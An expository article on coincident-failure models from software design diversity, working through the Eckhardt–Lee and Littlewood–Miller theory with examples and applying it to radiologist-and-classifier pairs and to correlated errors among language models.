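# Coincident-failure models from software design diversity applied to human-AI pairs

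## Two channels, one case: the question and the terms

Coincident-failure models are probability models of how often two parties working on the same problem are both wrong. Researchers built the best-known ones in the 1980s for safety software, where two separately written programs might monitor the same reactor so that if one failed, the other could still work. The same question comes up when a person is paired with a trained model, such as when a doctor and a piece of software examine the same image, or a reviewer checks an automated system's decisions.

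In a constructed example, a radiologist and an image classifier (a program trained on past scans to flag signs of cancer) examine the same mammograms, and each misses 5% of cancers. The clinic recalls the patient if either raises an alarm, so the pair misses a cancer only if both miss it. Multiplying these rates gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 women with cancer, each reader alone would miss 500 and the pair would miss 25.

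That figure of 25 is 5% of 500. It is right only if the classifier does no worse on the 500 cancers the radiologist missed than on the rest, and the two error rates don't show that. Suppose the classifier misses 200 of those 500 and 300 of the other 9,500. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, but the pair misses 200 cancers, or 2%, which is eight times the estimate of 25. Two miss rates of 5% are compatible with any joint rate from 0, if the misses never overlap, to 5%, if both readers miss the same 500 cancers.

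Real miss rates are much higher than 5%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 scans from the British health service, with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) was 54.1%, and the first human reader's was 43.7%. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports higher sensitivities from a randomised trial, 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Part of the gap between the studies presumably comes from how long each waited for missed cancers to appear, and from the difference between one reader and two.

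The British figures also allow a rough check on overlap. The software flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after the readers have cleared the woman. If its misses were independent of the readers' misses, it should have flagged about 54% of them, the same share as for cancers in general. The comparison is loose because some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier scan and no reader could have caught them, though such tumours are also one reason the software and the readers fail on the same cases.

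### The terms

A *case* is one input that calls for a decision, written x, or X when it is chosen at random. Each scan a clinic reads is one case. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, the standard tutorial on these models, use "demand" instead, a term from safety systems that sit idle until the plant needs them. The *case profile* is the probability with which each case, or class of cases, arises in use, for example 90% plain tumours and 10% faint ones. A *channel* is one of the two parties that process the same case, here the radiologist or the classifier.

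A channel's *failure probability* is the chance that it is wrong on a randomly drawn case, p_H for the person and p_M for the model. If the radiologist misses 2% of plain tumours and 32% of faint ones, then p_H = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05. If she moves to a clinic where 20% of tumours are faint, p_H rises to 8% with no change in her skill. Failure probability therefore depends on both the channel and the case profile. Littlewood and colleagues stress the same thing about software, whose reliability always means reliability in a particular environment. They also explain why probability applies even to a program with no randomness in it. Such a program will fail every time on an input that it has failed on once, but nobody knows which input will arrive next.

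The *joint failure probability*, J, is the chance that both channels fail on the same randomly drawn case. In the example with 200 shared misses among 10,000 cancers, J is 2%. A *1-out-of-2 system* fails only when both channels fail, so its failure probability is J, here 2% against 5% for either reader alone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, use it as their reference system and note that it can never do worse than either of its channels. This holds only if each channel can act by itself. A radiologist who may overrule the classifier's alarm can dismiss a correct one, so the pair is then no longer a 1-out-of-2 system.

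*Failure independence* is the condition J = p_H × p_M. If both rates are 5%, then J = 0.25%, and learning that the radiologist missed a case leaves the classifier's chance of missing it at 5%.

*Covariance* measures the departure from independence. For any two quantities that vary from case to case, it is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If each failure is scored as 1 and each success as 0, the covariance of the two failures is J − p_H × p_M, which in the example is 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.0175. Zero means independence, a positive value means that the channels fail together more often than multiplication predicts, and a negative value means less often. Engineers sometimes prefer a ratio. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, divides the joint rate by the product of the two failure probabilities and calls the result a dependency factor, which is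 8 here. The ratio can understate dependence when channels fail often. If both channels fail on the same 50% of cases, the factor is only 2.

*Conditional independence* is independence of the two failures once the case is fixed. Suppose a particular scan shows a tumour that would be missed by 40% of the radiologists who might be on duty and 30% of the models that the same training process might have produced. Under conditional independence, the chance that a randomly drawn radiologist and a randomly drawn model both miss it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The condition follows if the channels work without influencing each other. It is much weaker than failure independence. Because some scans are harder than others for both radiologists and models, it can hold on every scan and still leave J above the product of the two overall failure probabilities.

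People use "independent" to describe teams that never spoke, readers who did not see each other's notes, and failures that obey the multiplication rule, and it is easy to establish one of these and then claim another. In breast screening, the readers often don't even work separately. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of how clinics combine software with radiologists, distinguishes software that serves as an independent second reader, software that does triage (sorting the scans before people read them), and software that shows its marks to both radiologists during their routine reading in order to influence them. Conditional independence is straightforward to claim only for the separate second reader.

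### Misses and false alarms

So far "failure" has meant a missed cancer. A reader can also raise an alarm over a healthy woman, and a rule that reduces one error tends to increase the other. Suppose, again as a constructed example, that each reader misses 5% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans, with failure independence for both kinds of error:

| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
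|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 5% | 10% |
| Recall if either raises an alarm | 0.25% | 19% |
| Recall only if both raise an alarm | 9.75% | 1% |

The 19% is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, the chance that at least one of the two readers raises an alarm on a healthy scan. Screening produces many such false alarms because cancer is rare. At 60 cancers per 10,000 women, switching from one reader to the either-alarm rule finds about three more cancers and recalls roughly 900 more healthy women.

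Dependence also has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. Under the either-alarm rule, overlap between misses is harmful because cancers that both readers miss go undetected, but overlap between false alarms means fewer healthy women are recalled. If the two readers share 6 of their 10 percentage points of false alarms, the rule recalls 10 + 10 − 6 = 14% of healthy women instead of 19%. A single figure for the correlation between a person's and a model's errors would combine these harmful and helpful effects.

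The two error rates of a real pair also don't have to be similar. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software and the radiologists who read first missed cancers at nearly the same rate, 16.4% and 15.7%. On healthy scans, the software raised false alarms 28.5% of the time and the radiologists 15.5%. If both kinds of error were independent, an either-alarm rule for that pair would miss 2.6% of cancers and recall almost 40% of healthy women, which is too many for any screening service.

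A clinic can reduce the problem by sending alarms to a further stage. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, describe such an arrangement at six German sites. Two people read each mammogram and the software analysed it separately. A suspicious rating from either person, or the top risk score from the software, sent the case to a consensus conference. The conference decided whether to recall the patient and could dismiss correct alarms as well as false ones, so J covers only the first stage.

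### Where the question came from

The idea of checking one calculation with a different one is older than electronic computers. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, trace it to Dionysius Lardner's nineteenth-century account of Charles Babbage's calculating machines. Babbage himself recommended using two computers, meaning two people. Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s because the usual remedy for unreliable hardware is a spare copy, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, which Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen set out in a 1977 conference paper, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, without contact, in the hope that their faults will not coincide. All the versions run on each input, and a vote or comparison determines the output.

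Multiplying two programs' failure probabilities was attractive partly because testing for high reliability takes so many cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability no worse than one in a thousand takes about 4,600 consecutive test cases without a failure. Each further factor of ten in reliability takes ten times as many, so one in a million would take some 4.6 million. Two programs that had each passed the one-in-a-thousand test would together reach one in a million if their probabilities could be multiplied, but Littlewood and colleagues say bluntly that they cannot. Multiplying is tempting with scans for the same reason. Showing directly, at 99% confidence, that a radiologist and a classifier jointly miss no more than 0.25% of cancers would take about 1,840 consecutive cancers without a shared miss, which at 60 cancers per 10,000 women means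 screening around 300,000 women.

Industry adopted the method where a software fault could kill people. The best-known case is the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that each flight-control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with different software. When their results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The aircraft carries two dissimilar types of computer from different manufacturers, so four different programs can control its pitch. On one flight, both computers of one type failed after the air conditioning broke down and the temperature rose, and the Airbus engineers count this among the cases that justified having a second type. They have since found that keeping design teams separate is no longer enough to guarantee different designs. With fewer component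 suppliers left, teams that choose freely are increasingly likely to pick some of the same parts, so Airbus now has them agree on different ones.

The system that controls signals and switches at Rome's Termini station runs three programs, written by different teams in different languages, and takes a majority vote, according to Powell and colleagues. In Canada's CANDU reactors, as Bishop describes them, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms without a vote, which is the simplest form of a 1-out-of-2 system.

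Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against errors in the requirements. Airbus did not rest the A320's certification on diversity but treated it as an additional reason for confidence. For decades, cost confined the method to a few safety-critical industries. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many program versions written from one specification.

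### Three kinds of evidence about joint failure

Probability theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that conditional independence does not imply failure independence, and can identify the quantity that accounts for the difference. It cannot supply J for a particular pair, because the models contain terms that, as Littlewood and colleagues concede, nobody is likely to be able to estimate for a new system.

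To count coincident failures, researchers have many people write the same program, then run every version on the same inputs and record which versions fail on which input. A pool of 27 programs forms 351 pairs, so the results depend less on chance than they would with a single pair. These experiments can test the assumption of independence directly, and they have found that separately written programs do fail together. It is less certain how far the size of the effect carries over to other settings. Powell and colleagues point out that the large pools mostly came from students working on small programs, while experiments with professionals had only a few versions each.

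Data from people using computer advice concern the pair in question, a person and a model, and can show how often people catch a model's mistakes under a given study's conditions. They are harder to interpret than the program experiments because the person has often seen the model's answer before deciding, so the data mix the effects of shared difficulty with those of the model's influence. Many studies also report only each reader's sensitivity, but calculating J requires a case-by-case record of who missed what. For example, the miss rates of 16.4% and 15.7% in the cancer-enriched screening cohort are, on their own, compatible with any joint miss rate from zero to 15.7%.

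## Theory: why separately built programs fail together

Two programs can fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, even if their teams never communicated. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), explains why and illustrates the main idea with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. Someone picks a condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplication gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², which is 26%.

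The coins don't influence each other, but they land tails together slightly more often than their individual rates of tails would predict. This happens because both are always tossed under the same condition, and one condition favours tails. For a pair of programs, tails is a failure and the condition is the case both process.

### Programs as random draws

Chance enters Eckhardt and Lee's model twice, when a case is drawn from the case profile and when a team writes a program. A thousand teams working from the same specification would produce many different programs, some correct and others with faults in various places. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treat writing a program as drawing one at random from the population of all programs that could have resulted, with some more likely than others. Nobody could list this population or its probabilities, but the argument doesn't require it. Salako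 (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, points out that the population is finite, because every program has to fit in some computer's memory.

The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the share of this population that fails on case x. If 30% of teams would write a program that gets x wrong, then θ(x) = 0.3. Any particular program either always fails on x or never does, so the 0.3 reflects uncertainty about which program the team has written.

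A case can be difficult because the problem is hard to think through. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software, where the right response to a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program than the response to level flight in perfect conditions. But in this model a case also counts as difficult if the specification is ambiguous about it, if the programming tools mishandle it, or if debugging rarely reaches it. So the same cases would have a different θ if the teams worked differently.

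"Separate development" also has an exact meaning, namely that the two draws are independent. Salako's test of whether real teams meet this condition is that an observer inside one team, who sees everything it does, should be unable to tell whether another team exists. Real projects can fail this test. Littlewood and colleagues note that if one team finds a mistake in the common specification, the managers may send a correction to every team, which amounts to indirect communication between the teams.

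If the draws are independent, the chance that both programs fail on a given case x is

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

If θ(x) = 0.3, conditional independence means that 9% of pairs would fail together on x. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even advocates of diverse software might consider conditional independence an unattainable ideal. Eckhardt and Lee assume it anyway, but it still doesn't imply that two programs fail independently on a randomly chosen input.

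### From one case to all cases

Because the next case is unknown, the failure probabilities have to be averages over the case profile. Write E[·] for such an average. A randomly drawn program fails on a randomly drawn case with probability p = E[θ(X)], and two of them fail together with probability J = E[θ(X)²]. The link between these two quantities is the variance of θ, which is its average squared distance from its own mean:

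Var(θ) = E[(θ − p)²] = E[θ²] − 2p × E[θ] + p² = E[θ²] − p²

Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

J = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives only the first term on the right, p². The second term is a variance, which is never negative, so J can't be smaller than p². J equals p² only if θ has the same value on every case. Eckhardt and Lee observe that anyone who multiplies failure probabilities is assuming this, knowingly or not. At the other extreme, if every program fails on the same cases, then J = p and a second program adds no protection.

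How far failures depart from independence depends on the variance of difficulty across cases, not on its average. If half of all programs failed on each case, the programs would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent. Programs that rarely fail can still have strongly dependent failures. Eckhardt and Lee study a hypothetical distribution in which 98.98% of cases cause no program to fail and no case causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on about 2 cases in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on roughly 4 cases in 100 million, but working out E[θ²] from their distribution gives 6 in a million, about 145 times higher.

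Programs with a very low failure rate must have θ at or near zero on almost every case, so their failures come from a small remainder. Suppose all the failures fall within a fraction q of cases and θ is constant there. Then p = qθ and J = qθ², so J = p²/q. If only 1% of cases can cause failures, multiplying the two programs' failure rates underestimates J by a factor of 100, whatever the failure rate within that 1%. The relative error from multiplication therefore tends to be largest for very reliable software, where engineers most want to use it.

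### The second failure, given the first

Dividing J by p gives the chance that the second program fails on a case when the first has failed on it:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

Before the first program runs, the second program's chance of failure is E[θ]. If the first program fails, that chance rises by Var(θ)/E[θ], even though neither program affects the other. This is because the failure is evidence that the case is hard, and the second program has to process the same case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the case is x is multiplied by θ(x)/E[θ], so cases harder than average become more likely and easier ones less likely.

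The two programs' failures are dependent only for an observer who doesn't know which case has arrived, which includes anyone who has to predict how the pair will perform. Someone who knew the case would learn nothing about the second program from seeing the first one fail.

### Five cases and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues use a contrived example with five possible cases and four possible programs. Case 1 makes up 99% of use, and all four programs get it right.

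| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in use | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (10% of teams write it) | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| Program 2 (20%) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 3 (40%) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 4 (30%) | works | works | works | works | fails |
| θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
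| θ(x)² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Each θ(x) is the combined share of the programs that fail in that column. On case 3, for instance, it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Weighting the θ row by the probabilities in use gives

E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058

and doing the same with the last row gives

J = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037

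If the programs failed independently, J would be 0.0058² = 0.0000336, about 110 times lower than the observed 0.0037. Adding the second program reduces the failure rate from 0.58% to 0.37%, or by about a third, whereas under independence it would reduce the rate by a factor of 172.

If one program fails, the second also fails with probability 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%. Before the failure, the case was almost certainly case 1. The failure rules out case 1, and Bayes' rule then gives a 54% chance that it was case 4 and a 41% chance that it was case 3. Most teams' programs fail on each of these cases, which is why the second failure is so likely.

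The factor of 110 comes from an example with only four possible programs, two of which fail on exactly the same cases. In that example, 46% of all pairs have identical failures. Few real specifications would make teams converge that much, so the factor isn't an estimate for real software.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that cases and programs play exactly matching roles in the model. One can fix the case and draw two programs, as above, or fix the program and draw two cases. In the second version, a failure suggests that the program is a poor one and therefore more likely to fail again. This effect is small in the five-case example. A program that has failed once fails on a fresh case with probability 0.80%, up from 0.58%, whereas a second program fails on the case that the first failed on with probability 64%.

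### Two methods instead of one

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the two teams work under the same conditions and differ only by chance. A manager can also require them to work differently, for example in different programming languages or with different testing methods. This is *forced diversity*, and Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover it. Each method makes some programs more likely and others less likely or impossible, so each has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). On a fixed case the draws are still independent, and the two programs fail together with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over cases and applying the definition of covariance gives

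J = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If they use different methods, the covariance can be negative, because what is hard under one method may be easy under the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a constructed example, half of all cases need heavy arithmetic and the other half need precise timing. Four methods are available:

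| Method | Share of programs failing on arithmetic cases | Share failing on timing cases | Failure probability of one program | J for two programs by this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 6% | 5% | 0.26% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| C | 11% | 1% | 6% | 0.61% |
| D | 1% | 11% | 6% | 0.61% |

C and D have opposite weaknesses. For either type of case, the probability that a C program and a D program fail together is 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.11%, so J = 0.11%. Independence would give 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so the covariance is −0.25 percentage points.

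It takes very little to lose this advantage over independence. Suppose that the two types together make up only 1% of cases and that no program fails on the other 99%. A single C or D program now fails on 0.06% of cases, and multiplication gives 0.000036% for the pair. The true J is 0.0011%, about 30 times higher. The covariance has become positive even though the methods' weaknesses are as opposite as before. For it to be negative, cases that are harder than average for C must tend to be easier than average for D. When programs almost never fail, the average is so close to zero that there is hardly any room below it. (The mixed pair is still more than five times better than two C programs, so the diversity is worth having.)

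Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, in which researchers had deliberately planted errors in programs, and a positive one in the programs from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's large experiment. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

### What forced diversity guarantees

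Even with a positive covariance, mixing methods has a guaranteed benefit of a limited kind. On every case, (θ_A − θ_B)² is at least zero. Expanding the square and averaging over cases gives

E[θ_A × θ_B] ≤ ½ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

The left side is J for a mixed pair, and the right side is the average of J for two A programs and J for two B programs. So assigning a different method to each team does at least as well, on average, as tossing a coin to choose one method for both. The benefit is half the average squared difference between the difficulty functions, so it is zero only if they agree on every case that can arise.

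If AA and BB pairs have the same joint failure probability, an AB pair can't be worse than either. Salako concludes that an assessor with no figures can still justify mixing the two methods if there is good reason to think that AA and BB pairs would do equally well.

The condition concerns pairs, though, so equally reliable single programs don't necessarily satisfy it. In the constructed example, a single A program and a single B program each fail on 5% of cases, but an AB pair fails together on 0.30% of cases and an AA pair on 0.26%. The AB pair does worse because all of B's failures fall on timing cases, where A is also weakest. Littlewood and colleagues therefore claim slightly more than the inequality allows when they write that forced diversity always gives a more reliable pair if the reliabilities of the single versions stay fixed.

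Mixing methods doesn't help if one is better on every case. Salako shows that the mixed pair's joint failure probability then falls between those of the two unmixed pairs. B is better than D on both types of case, and the probabilities are 0.50% for BB, 0.55% for BD and 0.61% for DD. More generally, a second method may have quite different weaknesses from the first but still be so unreliable that it fails too often on the cases the first gets wrong. A manager who has found the best single method therefore can't assume that its best partner is a very different method.

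The reverse can also happen. C and D are each worse than A and B for a single program, but a CD pair, at 0.11%, beats AA, AB and BB. Littlewood and colleagues describe both possibilities and conclude that choosing between them requires detailed statistics on how each method affects failures, and these statistics are rarely available.

### More channels, and voting

The argument for mixing extends to systems that fail only when all n channels fail. Suppose there are n methods, and swapping their labels would leave every failure probability unchanged, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. Then the best design uses each method once. With fewer methods than channels, the best design spreads the methods across the channels as evenly as possible. For five channels and three methods, Littlewood and Miller prove that AABBC is better than AAABC.

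This follows from the inequality for pairs. If the methods are interchangeable, AAABC and ABBBC fail equally often. On any case, the average of their failure probabilities is θ_A θ_B θ_C × ½(θ_A² + θ_B²). The failure probability of AABBC is θ_A θ_B θ_C × θ_A θ_B, which can't be larger than that average.

All this depends on not knowing which kind of case will arrive. If someone knew that every case would be a timing case, they should use method C for both programs, which would fail together on 0.01% of cases, compared with 0.11% for a CD pair. Littlewood states generally that designs that are better on average become worse than the best alternative once we know enough to identify it.

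The same advice doesn't hold for majority voting among three programs. A 2-out-of-3 system fails when at least two of its programs fail, and Littlewood and colleagues report that three programs written by different methods can do worse than three written by the same method, which can do worse than three copies of a single program. They don't print the numbers, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose no program fails on 99% of cases, and the remaining 1% come in three equally common types. On each type, 90% of the programs written by two of the methods fail and none written by the third do, with a different method free of failures on each type.

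| System with majority voting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Three copies of one program | 0.60% |
| Three programs by the same method | 0.648% |
| Three programs by three different methods | 0.81% |

On each hard type, two of the mixed system's programs are each 90% likely to fail, so the vote fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With a single method, one of the three types is harmless, but the vote fails 97.2% of the time on the other two. If the mixed system needed only one of its three programs to be right, it would never fail.

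Voting among three programs gives a different result because a single failure on a case does no harm and three failures do no more harm than two. Six errors produce no wrong votes if each falls on a different case, two if they fall three to a case, and three if they fall two to a case. Forced diversity is meant to spread errors out, so it does harm if it only splits triple failures into double ones. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best 2-out-of-3 design without assuming conditions that nobody could check in practice.

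Voting can also do harm when all the teams use the same method. If 60% of programs fail on a case, then at least two of three randomly drawn programs fail on it with probability 64.8%, and adding more programs raises that probability. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which failures become rarer as the vote grows to seven programs, then more frequent as it grows further. They also prove that voting can't do worse than a single program, on average, if no more than half of the population fails on any case. Even then, voting may help much less than it would if programs failed independently. With their hypothetical distribution in which θ never exceeds 10%, a vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000 times. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, compared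 with five under independence.

### Pumps instead of programs

R. P. Hughes published nearly the same model for physical equipment in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's work. His model replaces the case with an operating environment, which can include the maintenance policy. Littlewood explains it with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, the environment is probably a stressful one for pumps of this type, so the second is also more likely to fail. If one environment in ten stopped every such pump and the rest stopped none, two pumps would fail together 10% of the time, as often as one pump alone.

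Unlike a program, a pump may fail today and start tomorrow under the same conditions. The model therefore uses a probability between 0 and 1 in place of the program's fixed success or failure, and the averages are calculated as before.

Littlewood extended Hughes's model to two types of component, just as he and Miller had extended Eckhardt and Lee's to two methods. The types might differ in design, or they might share a design but come from manufacturers whose tests remove different weaknesses. Using made-up records of 20 demands on a system with two components of each type, he estimated a joint failure probability of 0.0656 for a mixed pair, 0.0906 for two A components and 0.0756 for two B components. Mixing is therefore the best choice, even though the covariance is positive and the mixed pair's joint failure probability is higher than the 0.0288 that independence would give.

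The figures mean little, because Littlewood sorts the demands into environments by which components failed, a shortcut he admits is unrealistic. His estimates also start from the assumption that every failure probability is equally likely, which has a large effect with so few records. Raw proportions from the same data would give 0.025, 0.075 and 0.0625, but the ranking would stay the same.

As the example shows, the calculation needs to know how often each type of component fails in each environment. Engineers can often get this from past records for hardware, because factories make many copies of a pump and the copies work in a fairly small number of environments. Those records can come from quite different systems. Software, by contrast, involves only two or three programs and an enormous number of possible cases.

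### Averages and particular pairs

The joint failure probability in both software models is an average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might have written, but a project ends up with only one pair. In the five-case example the average is 0.37%, though no pair has that rate. In 42% of pairs, one program is program 4 and the other isn't, so they never fail together. In another 36%, each program is either 2 or 3, and the pair fails together on 0.85% of cases, which is worse than the average single program. The remaining 22% have rates between 0.05% and 0.55%.

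Eckhardt and Lee's theorem concerns what would happen over many repetitions of the whole process of writing two programs, so a single pair that never fails together is not a counterexample, even though it fails together less often than independence would predict. They anticipated this objection and compared it with calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses. Salako adds the same caution about comparing methods, since a particular mixed pair may be worse than a particular unmixed one even if mixed pairs are better on average.

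For a particular pair of programs, the relevant covariance is between their actual failures. The formula has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's, but without the difficulty functions. Calculating the covariance exactly would require knowing every case on which each program fails, and a team that knew this would correct the programs instead.

Safety requirements also tend to be stated in terms of how confident one can be that a particular system's failure probability is below some limit, rather than as an average. If the limit were 0.1% in the five-case example, 51% of pairs would meet it, which can't be worked out from the average of 0.37% alone. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the better design can even depend on which measure is used. In one of their hypothetical cases, adding a second program only halves the average failure probability, from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the limit that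 one can claim with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. This could happen if the better programs all shared the same few faults, while the extra faults in the worse ones were scattered over different cases.

Even the average is usually impractical to estimate, because θ(x) is the share of a population of programs that fail on input x, and estimating it takes many programs written to the same specification. Some experiments have produced that many, but no commercial project would pay for them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the Eckhardt–Lee model as essentially conceptual because the variance it depends on is so hard to estimate.

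More crudely, testers can divide the cases into classes and measure how often each program fails in each class. Suppose they could only tell case 1 from the other four in the five-case example. The average program fails on 58% of cases in the hard class, which makes up 1% of use. Assuming independence within each class gives 0.01 × 0.58² = 0.34%. This is close to the true 0.37% and a hundred times higher than plain multiplication, so most of the dependence in this example comes from the difference between the two classes. Littlewood and colleagues would let a regulator use such a figure only as a lower limit on the failure probability developers may claim. Difficulty usually varies within a class too, which should raise the true rate above such an estimate.

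## Theory: a person and a trained model as the two channels

Neither channel in Littlewood and Miller's formula has to be a program. Littlewood and colleagues expect the same mathematics to describe the common mistakes of different people doing the same task. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied it to a person searching mammograms for tumours and a program doing the same search. With a person and a model in place of the two programming methods, the formula becomes

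J = p_H × p_M + Cov(θ_H(X), θ_M(X))

This holds if the two work apart, so that neither sees the other's answer before giving one. (A person who sees the model's answer first may be swayed by it, which calls for a different formula.)

### Who and what the populations are

The human population is the staff who might be on duty, each weighted by the share of cases they handle. θ_H(x) is the chance that whoever receives case x gets it wrong, so it changes if the clinic hires trainees or rearranges the rota.

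θ_H(x) also includes one person's variation from day to day. A radiologist may miss a tumour at the end of a long shift that she would have caught in the morning. Suppose θ_H(x) = 0.3 for some scan. Perhaps 30% of the radiologists would always miss it and the rest never would, or perhaps every one of them would miss it three times in ten. J for a radiologist and a model is the same either way. But if the same radiologist reads the scan twice, having forgotten it in between, the chance that she misses it both times is 30% on average in the first situation and 9% in the second. Strigini and colleagues distinguish these two benefits of a second look. Repetition is enough to catch random lapses, whereas systematic errors call for a reader, or an algorithm, with different weaknesses.

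The other population consists of the models that a training process might produce. Developers choose an architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), training data and an optimisation procedure, and a random seed determines details such as the network's starting values. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) treats these choices as the counterpart of Littlewood and Miller's programming methods. It overstates the theory in concluding that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated, since the covariance may also be positive.

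Two training runs produce different models even when every choice is held fixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes many runs on a standard set of small photographs that differed only in their random seed. The networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly on average, and the best runs exceeded 95%, about a tenth fewer errors. The spread matched what independent errors on individual images would produce, so the best runs were hardly better than the others on new images. A clinic that trained a hundred models and kept the top scorer would therefore gain very little in p_M, although the models would still differ in which cases they got wrong.

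### One fixed model

In practice a clinic installs one model. If that model is deterministic, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so θ_M(x) is 1 on every case it gets wrong and 0 on every other case. The cases it gets right then drop out of the average, which leaves

J = E[θ_H(X) × θ_M(X)] = p_M × (the staff's failure rate on the cases the model gets wrong)

The staff's failure rate on the cases the model gets wrong is therefore the quantity to measure. It can differ greatly from p_H, their failure rate on all cases.

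With a fixed model, the person's and the model's failures are conditionally independent given the case, because the case determines the model's answer and leaves it no way to vary with the person's failure. The staff's failure rate still has to reflect the conditions in which each case arises. If most of the model's errors occur on scans taken at night, the relevant rate is the night staff's.

Many language models generate words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently the next time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore had each of 38 models answer every question five times. When a model's answers vary, θ_M(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula needs a weighted average, in which a case the model gets wrong in four attempts out of five counts four times as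 much as a case it gets wrong once.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate the covariance between a reader and a machine. With a fixed model, developers don't need to estimate it separately. They can run the model on a large set of cases with known answers, pick out its errors, and have the staff judge those cases without seeing the model's answers. This saves the staff a great deal of time, because if p_M is 4.9%, 500 of the model's errors contain as many joint failures, on average, as 10,200 randomly chosen cases.

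Staff who received only cases the model got wrong would soon notice that the cases were unusual. Strigini and colleagues raise a similar worry about trials in which cancers are much more common than in ordinary screening, since this may change how people read. Mixing in ordinary cases helps, but it saves less time. Another option is to record the staff's answers once on a large set of ordinary cases. For each new model, the developers can then run it on the same set and count how often it fails where the staff failed, without any new readings.

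### Replacing the model

If J is too high, switching to another model can lower it only if the new model fails on different cases. There is now considerable evidence that language models share many of their failures.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Three of the most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. With error rates near 8%, this implies that when one of them was wrong, another was wrong about 60% of the time. Someone who replaced one of these models with another would therefore keep most of the cases on which a human check is needed. (Some of these shared errors may really be mistakes in the reference answers.)

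Choosing a model from a different company made little difference to how strongly errors were correlated. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation fell to 0.07 between a leading model and a small one whose weights anyone can download, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. With a small model, the buyer would get a different θ_M but also a much larger p_M.

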